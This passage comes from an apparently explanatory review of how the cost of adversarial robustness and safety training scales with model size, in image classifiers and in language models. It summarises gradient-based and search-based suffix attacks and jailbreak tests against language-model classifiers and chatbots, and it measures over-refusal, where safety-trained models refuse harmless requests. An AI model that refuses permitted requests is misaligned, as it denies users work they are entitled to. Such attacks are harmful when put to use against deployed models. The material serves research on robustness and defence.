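The trend is also hard to attribute to size, because the models differ in architecture, training method, image resolution and data quality. SwinV2-L, a transformer with 198 million parameters, has a success rate of 16.8%, whereas the line predicts 30.1%. That 13-point difference is as large as the drop the line predicts for a tenfold increase in parameters. The line also can't continue indefinitely, since it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters.

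Larger models in the sample usually had more training data (the correlation is 0.59), so the study fitted a second formula that includes both:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images)

The coefficient for size barely changes, while the one for data shrinks from 3.16 to 0.46. This suggests that the amount of data doesn't explain the trend with size. The study first converted the two variables into uncorrelated combinations (principal components), but if both combinations stay in the fit, the result is the same as that of an ordinary regression. The conversion also can't correct for factors the two variables leave out, so differences in data quality or training method could still account for part of the 12.53.

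A smaller problem with the averages is that, when altered image sets had no matching originals, the study estimated the success rate from a different set of clean images. In a check on 19 attacks, this method gave rates 3.1 points too low on average, though it ranked the models consistently.

### Choices that explain the disagreements

Several of the apparent contradictions arise because the studies used different attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that wider standard networks resist one-step attacks better. Sun and colleagues widened a small network (four convolutional and three fully connected layers) and found no real gain in robustness against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches more thoroughly for a damaging change. The 2025 comparison used no such search and found a large gain. All three results can be true, because larger undefended networks may better resist weak or random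 changes but still be easy to fool with a thorough search.

The choice of attack also explains an older disagreement about CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes earlier experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in which adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy. A year later, Mądry and colleagues' networks lost 7.9 and 13.3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The earlier work had trained against one-step attacks, which a network can learn to resist without becoming robust to PGD.

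Xie and Yuille's results show how misleading a weak test can be. They trained one ResNet-152 on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and another on attacked images only:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10 steps | Accuracy under 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Attacked only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

With a ten-step test, the network trained on both kinds of image seems more robust, and it loses only 0.9 points of clean accuracy. With 2,000 steps, it has about half the robust accuracy of the other network. A study that tested with ten steps could have concluded that robustness barely reduces clean accuracy at this size. The size of this error can also vary between networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports an extreme case in which a WideResNet-70-16,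 its largest design, had 71.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 60.6% under stronger attacks.

Studies also disagree because they train against attacks of different strengths. When Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 with five attack steps instead of 30, its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 67.0% and its robust accuracy fell from 39.2% to 35.9%. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with two steps instead of ten had 3.0 points more clean accuracy and 3.1 points less robust accuracy. That gain in clean accuracy is larger than the one the same paper's largest network got from having seven times as many parameters. If researchers save compute by using fewer steps for their large networks, the loss of clean accuracy will seem to shrink with size even if size makes no difference.

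A network's design details can matter as much as its depth. Most ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals using averages over many images. Xie and Yuille found that these averages differ considerably between attacked and clean images, so mixing the two in training causes problems. They switched to group normalisation, which rescales each image separately, and trained on both kinds of image. ResNet-152 then had 67.5% clean and 39.0% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with training on attacked images only, at almost the same robustness. Going from 152 to 638 layers raised clean accuracy by a similar 5.1 points. Researchers who changed the normalisation between model sizes could easily mistake its effect for an effect of scale.

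In another version, the network kept separate averages for clean and attacked images. With the attacked averages, it had 38.3% robust accuracy and 64.4% clean accuracy, which was 14.5 points below the standard network's clean accuracy. With the clean averages, its clean accuracy was 79.3%, slightly above the standard network's. Someone who paired that number with the 38.3% robust accuracy would conclude that robustness had increased clean accuracy. But a network in use can't switch averages this way, because images don't come labeled as clean or attacked.

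Other disagreements come from comparing different points or features of the trade-off curve. Wu and colleagues found that a wider network can look no more robust at a fixed robustness weight, but clearly more robust once the weight is tuned. Deng and colleagues found that larger networks lose more robust accuracy as they gain clean accuracy, which describes the shape of the curve, not the accuracy cost. The ConvNeXt accuracy costs calculated earlier from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* shrink with size if the standard model had ordinary training, but stay level if it was pretrained on more data.

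Debenedetti and colleagues' pessimism about compute is also compatible with a shrinking accuracy cost. They measured how slowly robust accuracy rises, and a network's accuracy can improve much faster on clean images than on attacked ones. For the WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 alone, error under attack fell by 5% from the smallest size to the largest, while error on clean images fell by 16%.

### Disagreements that remain

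Two ImageNet studies disagree even though most of these choices are the same. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* found that robustness reduced accuracy less in Wide ResNet-50-2 than in ResNet-50, while *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* found that it reduced accuracy more. The most likely explanation is the training recipe, and it isn't clear which trend would remain after careful tuning.

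Hou and Liu's mixed result on Tiny-ImageNet also remains unexplained. At low levels of robustness, the larger network lost more accuracy than the smaller one. This could be chance, or the benefit of size could depend on the dataset and the level of robustness.

The trend in the error ratio is less clear than the trend in the point gap. The ratio fell by 6% between Mądry and colleagues' two networks, which may be noise, and by 6% from ResNet-152 to ResNet-338. For the three ConvNeXts trained for 50 passes, it fell by between 5% and 17%. It rose by 5% for the ConvNeXts in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, but these were compared with pretrained standard versions, which had learned from more data. So there is fairly good evidence that larger robust networks make fewer extra mistakes, and weaker evidence that robust training benefits more from scale than standard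 training does.

Researchers also disagree about why robust networks fall short. Xie and Yuille suggest that even a 152-layer network is too small to fit attacked images well, while Prach and Lampert's results point to a shortage of data. Both could be right in their own settings. Xie and Yuille trained on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and used a large budget, so their networks had more to fit and more data to learn from.

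The WideResNet grid suggests that data is the main limit on accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding unlabelled photographs raised the smallest network's clean accuracy by 6.1 points and its robust accuracy by 7.6, while moving from the smallest network to the largest without them raised each by only 2.4. With the extra photographs, the same increase in size still raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points, slightly more than without them, but raised clean accuracy by only 1.2, half as much as without them. To find out whether extra data makes the accuracy lost to robustness shrink faster or more slowly with size, researchers would have to train standard networks on the same photographs at every size.

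## What does the choice of measure do to results on language models?

Defending a language model can have drawbacks other than lower classification accuracy. A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests may score lower on tests of knowledge or reasoning, refuse harmless requests, or need more compute to train. These drawbacks may change differently as models grow, so it is even easier than with image classifiers to reach opposite conclusions about the effect of model size, depending on the measure.

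### Different treatments and different taxes

Adversarial training means the same for text as for images. General safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, usually from a fixed set of examples and without attacking the model being trained. Many other studies only test released models of different sizes. They have no control, which would be a model of the same size without the defence.

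Researchers often call the cost of safety training an "alignment tax". Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

alignment tax = Φ(before safety training) − Φ(after safety training)

where Φ is the model's score on tests of general ability. This is the clean-accuracy cost under another name, except that the definition doesn't fix how safe the model has to become.

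"Safety tax" has at least three meanings. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the reasoning accuracy that a model loses in safety training. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model's refusal rate on sensitive questions minus its refusal rate on benign ones. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a pattern across many models, in which those that resist attacks better also tend to refuse more harmless requests. Only the first is a comparison between a model and the same model without safety training.

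### Adversarial training across three orders of magnitude

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of adversarial training and size in language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They made classifiers from ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and from models in the newer and stronger Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The classifiers had six tasks: recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chatbots refuse harmful requests.

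All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. One picks the tokens at random, one uses the model's gradients to choose them, and one searches for them using only the model's outputs. Howe and colleagues measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This connects to robust accuracy by

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

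Two models with the same attack success rate can differ in robust accuracy if their clean accuracies differ. On film reviews, the smallest Pythia classifier had at least 86.1% clean accuracy and the largest at least 95.5%. If attacks succeeded 10% of the time against both, those clean accuracies would give robust accuracies of 77.5% and 86.0%.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, model size made no visible difference. Robustness varied less with size in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia.

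Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

### The same training runs counted three ways

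Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute than smaller ones to reach the same attack success rate. They call the larger models more sample-efficient and less compute-efficient, based on the same runs.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that the number of rounds needed falls with the number of parameters N, as N^(−a). If every round uses the same number of examples and attack steps, its compute is proportional to N. All Pythia models were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to N as well. Therefore

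- rounds needed ∝ N^(−a)
- defence compute ∝ N^(1−a)
- defence compute as a share of pretraining compute ∝ N^(−a)

If a lies between 0 and 1, the defence takes fewer rounds and a smaller share of pretraining compute as models grow, but more operations in total. With a = 0.4, a model 100 times as large needs about a sixth as many rounds and 16 times as much compute. This value of a corresponds to the exponent of 0.60 for defence compute in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*.

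A company that has to find or write attacked examples by hand would care about the number of rounds. One that pays for computing time would care about total operations. One deciding whether to add a defence to a model it is training anyway might look at the share. The share is less certain for Qwen2.5 because its makers haven't published how much text each size was trained on. Howe and colleagues assume 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others.

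Counting in rounds also favours the large models because the attack they train against strengthens faster per round. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, the smallest Pythia model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, while the gradient-based attack strengthened from 8 search steps to 64 over each run. By the fifth round, the largest model was training against 64 steps and the smallest against about 13. Some of the apparent benefit of size per round may come from these stronger training examples. They also take more compute to generate, which makes the large model look worse when the same runs are measured in operations.

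Some of the difference also comes from how robust the models were before adversarial training. Within each family, models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so large models that started out more robust kept their advantage but didn't extend it. They therefore reach a fixed target sooner, but measuring the improvement per round would show little effect of size.

The choice of test attack also matters. When the attack put its string nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it put the string at the start, no model size was reliably robust. Training on random strings helped small models more against the gradient-based attack, lowering the attack success rate from above 95% to below 75%.

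### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues also ask whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute. For each Pythia size, they estimate how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on spam, and plot this against the compute spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means

A = k × D^s

where A is attack compute, D is defence compute, s is the slope and k sets the height of the line. At a slope of 1, a defender who doubles D forces the attacker to double A. All the measured slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defence compute would raise the attacker's bill by only 41%.

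The slope of the lines means that, at any fixed model size, attackers have the advantage if both sides keep doubling their compute. But the lines also move up and to the left as models grow, so a given amount of defence compute gives more protection. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. A summary that reports only the slope or only the shift will therefore mislead.

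Part of the movement can be an effect of the units. Suppose that a larger model makes every attack step and every training round m times as expensive, and changes nothing else. The new line is

A = k × m^(1−s) × D^s

With a slope of 0.5 and m = 100, the line rises tenfold, even though the attacker still needs the same number of steps and the defender the same number of rounds. Dividing both quantities by pretraining compute removes this effect. Howe and colleagues plot the results both ways.

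The height of the lines is harder to interpret than their slope, because attack compute covers a single input, while defence compute is used once and protects every input. An attacker who needs a million successes therefore needs far more compute against the same defence than an attacker who needs one.

### Did these classifiers lose clean accuracy?

None of these quantities is a clean-accuracy cost. Howe and colleagues also graph clean accuracy for every model size during adversarial training, and it usually stayed level or rose compared with the same classifier before that training. On this evidence, the cost was about zero at every size, so it had little room to shrink.

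Image classifiers, by contrast, lose several points of accuracy even at small perturbation budgets. The kind of attack probably explains much of the difference. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly can corrupt the features that a standard classifier relies on, whereas an added string leaves the original text intact, and a classifier can learn to ignore it. Two of the tasks even include an instruction to ignore anything after the relevant words.

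The measurements could still have missed small accuracy costs, because each used only 500 examples. At that sample size, an accuracy of 98% has a standard error of 0.6 points. A change in the accuracy cost between two model sizes combines four such measurements, so its standard error is about 1.3 points if they are independent. The error ratio is too noisy to be useful here, because a model with 98% accuracy makes only ten mistakes. An accuracy loss too small to detect with 500 examples could still correspond to a sizeable compute multiplier.

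The control is also imperfect because adversarial training included clean examples, which gave the classifiers extra training on their task. The smallest model received sixty rounds of 1,000 examples, as many as in its entire original fine-tuning, while the largest received only 5,000 additional examples. If this extra training raised clean accuracy, it could have hidden some of the accuracy lost to robustness, especially in the small models. A fairer control would continue training each standard classifier on clean examples for equally long.

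### General safety training with controls of the same size

The best-known claim that the alignment tax shrinks with size comes from a 2022 paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on human judgements of their answers. The small models then did worse on standard language tests than pretrained models of the same size. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than their pretrained counterparts when the tests had no worked examples, and about equally well when they did.

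This is a crossover of the kind that Loftus described, so no change of unit can remove it. But the training aimed at helpfulness as well as harmlessness. A model that has learned to follow instructions may do better on tests without examples for that reason alone, and this gain could outweigh a loss from safety training. The result reflects the combined effect of both aims, and it does not measure resistance to a deliberate attack.

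Sun and colleagues made a more recent comparison over a much narrower range. They took the released chatbot versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and gave each the same additional safety training on 10,000 examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. The table shows how the training changed scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Its last row is the score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, where higher means safer.

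| | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval before safety training | 22.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% |
| IFEval after safety training | 17.2% | 51.4% | 57.3% |
| Loss in points | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Retained share | 76% | 94% | 89% |
| Error ratio | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Safety score after training | 86.5 | 69.2 | 90.5 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the accuracy loss grows when measured in points or as an error ratio, but shrinks when measured as retained share or in log-odds. None of the four measures shows a steady trend across all three sizes. The models also reached different levels of safety, and the 3B model, which lost the least accuracy, became the least safe.

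Chance could account for much of this. IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives each loss a standard error of 2 to 3 points if the scores before and after are independent. The losses of the 3B and 7B models differ by 3.7 points, which is less than one standard error of that difference.

The trend reverses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. With DPO, the drop in IFEval score shrinks as models grow, from 6.5 points to 2.2 and then 1.1. The two training methods still show opposite trends when the drop is divided by the gain in safety. For each point gained on StrongREJECT, the three model sizes lost 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15 IFEval points with supervised fine-tuning, and 0.18, 0.13 and 0.06 with DPO.

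Much of the loss from safety training was avoidable. Sun and colleagues argue that safety training harms other abilities partly because its updates overlap with directions in the model's parameters that support those abilities. Their method calculates the gradients of the loss on small sets of general questions and removes the part of each safety update that lies along those gradients. To a first approximation, the update then leaves performance on the general questions unchanged. With supervised fine-tuning, the method turned the smallest model's 5.4-point loss on IFEval into a 1.3-point gain and cut the 7B model's loss from 7.0 points to 1.3. Safety scores fell by about 1 to 3 points. With this method, the smallest model benefits from safety training and the larger ones lose, which is the opposite of the 2022 pattern.

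Combining cost and benefit in one score creates further problems. Sun and colleagues average each model's percentage change over ten tests, four of them about safety. For the 7B model, ordinary safety fine-tuning gives an average gain of 33.9%. One safety test contributes 30.1 of those points, because its score rose from 16.0 to 64.2, an increase of 301%. Over the other nine tests, the average gain is about 4%. Sun and colleagues treat the average only as a summary and advise reading it with the individual scores. If small and large models start from different safety scores, a trend in such an average could come almost entirely from that difference.

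All three models had already been through some safety training before Sun and colleagues began. Their control therefore has that earlier training but not the additional treatment, so they measure only the tax from that treatment.

### Reasoning accuracy lost at one size

Huang and colleagues measured a much larger loss of accuracy in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They gave s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, 1,000 examples of safe behaviour from either SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning, or DirectRefusal, whose examples contain a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. Reasoning accuracy is the average over three tests of mathematics and science, and the harmful score is the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully.

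| | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The tax is measured against the same reasoning model before safety training, and it is 7.1 points with one dataset and 30.9 with the other. The choice of undefended model matters here as much as it does for images. The SafeChain model is 15.6 points more accurate than the original chatbot, so a comparison with the chatbot would show no tax, although the SafeChain model also gives harmful answers nearly twice as often as the chatbot.

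All the models in this study have 32 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether the tax changes with size. But its results show that a difference in recipe could easily be mistaken for an effect of size. If researchers used SafeChain for a large model and DirectRefusal for a small one, the tax might seem to shrink by more than 20 points even if size made no difference.

Safety training can also lower a model's accuracy without making it safer. LIMO, another reasoning model in the study, lost 8.1 points on a science test after training on SafeChain, while its harmful score rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

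### Refusal as the cost

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer process is less useful, even if it has lost no knowledge. Researchers call this over-refusal. Tests of knowledge or reasoning mostly don't detect it because their questions rarely sound dangerous.

A model with no safety training seldom refuses anything, so the standard model's rate of needless refusal is close to zero at every size. Unlike accuracy, the treated model's rate of needless refusal alone is therefore a fair estimate of the treatment's effect. An untreated control is still useful because small models sometimes give muddled answers that a grader could mistake for refusals.

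Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compared models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters after fine-tuning them on various mixtures of safety data and helpfulness data. For each mixture, it reported a violation rate, the share of responses that broke the safety rules, and a false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests the model refused. The smaller model needed a higher proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the larger one, and the larger one achieved a better balance between the two rates. Testing several mixtures at each size made this a comparison of trade-off frontiers, which few later studies of language models have attempted, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

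Zahraei and colleagues looked for a trend with model size across many models and found none. They put 864 questions from opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. The questions included 29 sensitive ones, on subjects such as religious tolerance and domestic violence, and 47 benign ones, such as how important family is. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones, a safety tax of 11.5 percentage points. Across the 17 safety-trained models with published sizes, the rank correlation between size and tax was 0.169 (p = 0.517).

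This is weak evidence in either direction. With only 17 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the tax could have a moderate tendency to shrink with size or a fairly strong tendency to grow. The models also come from different developers, and differences in their training methods could easily hide an effect of size. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training recipe drives the tax, and their evidence for this is better because it holds size fixed. In OLMo-32B, a model whose developers published each stage of its training, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

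The correlation between this tax and model size has no untreated control. The tax compares a model's refusals on one kind of question with its refusals on another, which can hide a large cost. A model that refused every question would have a tax of zero, the same as a model that refused none.

The same OLMo model refused nearly four times as many sensitive questions after the later stages of training, but the answers it did give came closer to the survey results, with a score that rose from 0.599 to 0.667 out of 1. Someone who graded only the answers would conclude that the later stages had helped. Across the models, the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers when they refused matched the surveys slightly better than the answers they gave freely (0.718 compared with 0.690). Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto" because it suggests that the models still have the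 knowledge but safety training stops them from expressing it.

### Released models compared by size

Deniz and colleagues tested 121 models on safety, security and privacy. Across all of them, resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) correlated negatively, at −0.39, with the score for avoiding needless refusals. They call this the safety tax, but because the models differ in many ways, the correlation doesn't show how much any one model lost through safety training.

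Their results for individual families are more informative about size. In this table, a higher refusal score means fewer needless refusals, and a higher jailbreak score means more resistance to attack:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Refusal score | Jailbreak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 27B | 84.3, 94.6 | 53.5, 48.0 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 70B | 81.9, 94.0 | 67.6, 47.8 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B, 31B | 69.7, 85.3 | 45.6, 73.6 |
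| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 122B | 69.0, 79.0 | 54.5, 99.2 |
| GPT-oss | 20B, 120B | 74.5, 72.4 | 87.7, 91.9 |

In Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the largest model is better on both scores, which is evidence that the trade-off improves with size. For Qwen3.5, nearly all of the improvement comes below 4 billion parameters, and the 4B model already scores 78.5 and 98.6. On the refusal score alone, the cost also appears to shrink in Gemma 3 and Llama 3, making four families out of five. But the larger models in those two families are also easier to jailbreak, so they may just refuse less of everything, which would put them at a different point on the same trade-off curve.

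The Llama figures don't repeat the pattern in Meta's report, where the larger model had the better balance. Even between the 8B and 70B models, the refusal score rises from 90.3 to 94.0 while the jailbreak score falls from 55.4 to 47.8. This doesn't refute Meta's finding, because the two models come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, and the tests differ from Meta's. Each released model also gives only one data point, whereas Meta compared several mixtures.

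Small models may also resist some attacks only because they are less capable. One of the jailbreak tests encodes the harmful request, and a model that can't decode it can't comply. Howe and colleagues avoid a related problem by counting only inputs the model handled correctly before the attack.

Over-refusal scores depend heavily on which harmless requests a test uses. Deniz and colleagues average four tests. GPT-oss-120B scores 95.7 on one with clearly harmless requests and 14.8 on another whose requests come close to forbidden subjects. A trend with model size on the first test might not appear on the second.

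Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, measure only how often attacks succeed. They tested 32 open models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and found no consistent relation between size and safety. Attacks succeeded less often against larger Gemma models, but more often against larger models in the GPT-oss, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families. The study has no untreated controls and measures neither lost ability nor needless refusal, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of robustness. Its only relevance to that cost is its evidence that models of different sizes can't be assumed to be equally robust.

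Evidence on whether larger models are safer also depends on the attacks. Li and colleagues rank GPT-oss-20B as safer than GPT-oss-120B, while Deniz and colleagues give the larger model a higher score for resisting jailbreaks. For Gemma 3, Li and colleagues find that safety improves with size, but Deniz and colleagues find that it declines slightly from 12 to 27 billion parameters. Li and colleagues score each model by the most successful of several attacks on each dataset, whereas Deniz and colleagues average over three tests.

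The definition of a harmful response can also change the direction of the trend. Li and colleagues count a reasoning model's response as unsafe if either its written reasoning or its final answer is harmful. Under this rule, the rate of unsafe responses to one set of harmful requests rises by 6.3 points from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B. The rate rises by only 1.8 points if just the final answer is counted, and it falls by 1.8 points when the reasoning is switched off.

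## Would the cost reach zero at unlimited scale?

In several of the image-classifier studies, larger networks lose less accuracy when they are made robust. This accuracy loss may keep falling towards zero as networks grow, or it may level off above zero, in which case robustness will always reduce accuracy somewhat, however large the models get. The range of sizes researchers have tested is usually too narrow to tell which.

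### Two curves that agree over the tested sizes

Suppose that s is a network's size relative to the smallest one tested, and that the cost in points follows one of these curves:

- no floor: cost = 12 × s^(−0.15)
- floor of 3 points: cost = 3 + 9 × s^(−0.23)

| Relative size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with no floor | 12.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
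| Cost with a floor | 12.0 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Between sizes 1 and 100, the curves are never more than about 0.2 points apart. In the earlier example with 10,000 test images, each measured cost had a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points, so an experiment over this range couldn't tell the curves apart. They are a full point apart only at size 10,000, and reaching that size would mean training a network a hundred times larger than the largest one tested. Many studies cover a much narrower range than a hundredfold. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts, for example, differ only threefold in size.

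Theorists approach the question from the other end, by asking what the best possible classifiers could do. At a required robust accuracy r,

floor = S* − R*(r)

Here S* is the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, which always picks the most probable label, and R*(r) is the highest clean accuracy of any classifier that reaches r. The floor depends on the data and the attack, not on the model. Real robust models may lose further accuracy because they are too small, were trained on too little data or were trained badly.

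### A floor that more data can't remove

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which the accuracy cost of robustness can't fall to zero. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each of which is random noise shifted slightly, by η, towards the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any single weak feature is almost useless, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

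An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can make all the weak features correlate with the wrong label. Averaging them then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this problem. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't have more than 19% robust accuracy. The minimum accuracy cost is about 4.9 points if the required robust accuracy is 95%, and about 2.5 points if it is 50%. A larger model or more data wouldn't lower these minimums, because the limit applies to every possible classifier.

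*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports a proof that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness also remains for a simplified transformer that learns a task from labelled examples in its prompt, even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that ordinary image datasets have no such floor. They show that if any two inputs from different classes are at least a distance 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy even when an attacker can move each input by up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member, and a change smaller than r can't bring an input closer to another class than to its own.

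They then measured the distances in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about seven times the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, all four datasets passed the test.

But distances between sampled images are weak evidence about whole classes, as Tsipras and colleagues' problem shows. With 10,000 noisy features, two inputs from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attacker's budget. Even the closest such pair among tens of thousands of inputs would be that far apart. So a dataset drawn from this problem would look well separated, even though the trade-off is certain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full distribution,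 but they expect that images of different classes rarely lie close together.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider two overlapping classes and place no limit on the classifier's complexity. They prove that the best robust classifier's decision boundary lies within a distance proportional to ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a distance proportional to √ε if it has corners.

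Near the boundary, both labels are almost equally likely, so misplacing it by a small distance w should lower accuracy only on the order of w². With a smooth boundary, halving a small budget would therefore cut the upper limit on the lost accuracy to about a quarter. At any fixed budget, the floor can still be above zero. For smooth boundaries, the constant in the distance limit typically grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, so the guarantee can be loose for images.

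### Too little data

If the floor is zero or small, something else must explain the accuracy losses that researchers measure. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for a standard network. The robust network could fit the training images but generalized to new ones less well than the standard one.

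Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how a shortage of data can make robust training reduce accuracy, even when a perfect robust model exists and every training label is right. Suppose a model must learn three weights, whose true values are 1, 0 and some third number. Its one training example reveals only the third weight. The model picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the other two to 0.

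Now add a correctly labelled example that reveals only the sum of the first two weights, which is 1. The smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right before, is now wrong. If the second input varies so much more than the first that an error in its weight counts ten times as much, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25, or 2.75. Adversarial training also adds correct examples that constrain the model in some directions and can increase its error in others. With enough data to determine all the weights, the problem disappears.

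On this account, the accuracy cost should fall to zero as data increase, but a larger model trained on the same data may not help, because it has more weights that the data don't determine. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and they suggest that it would vanish with infinite data. But CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so this extrapolation has the same weakness as extrapolating from small models to unlimited size.

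Tsipras and colleagues report a different trend. With very few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, and it reduced accuracy only as they added more images. Both trends could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a proof by Min and colleagues that the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero if the attacker is weak enough, but remains even with infinite data if the attacker is stronger. Min and colleagues tested this only in simulations.

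Extra unlabelled images also reduced the cost. Raghunathan and colleagues used a standard model to label 500,000 additional photographs, then added them to a robust model's training data. Without these photographs, the cost was 7.9 points, as in Mądry and colleagues' results. With them, standard training gave 96.4% clean accuracy and adversarial training 91.8%, a cost of 4.6 points. Robust accuracy also rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. This comparison is fairer than most because the standard model was trained on the extra photographs too.

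Even if the accuracy cost could fall to zero, getting close might take an impossible amount of data. Prach and Lampert's lookup-table problem has a perfect robust classifier that no method can learn from a realistic sample. They also calculated how much data would always be enough. If some classifier is perfectly robust at a budget of δ, then 37 × (1/δ)^d training examples, with 1/δ rounded up and d the number of input values, give 99% robust accuracy at half that budget. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and a final budget of 8/255, that is about 10^3,700 images. The true requirement is surely much lower, because real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

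### Too few parameters, or too many

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason why robust models may need to be very large. They study how smooth a model can be, as measured by the Lipschitz constant of its output, Lip, which is lower for smoother models. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples of dimension d more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, they prove that, up to constants and logarithms,

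Lip ≥ √(n × d / p)

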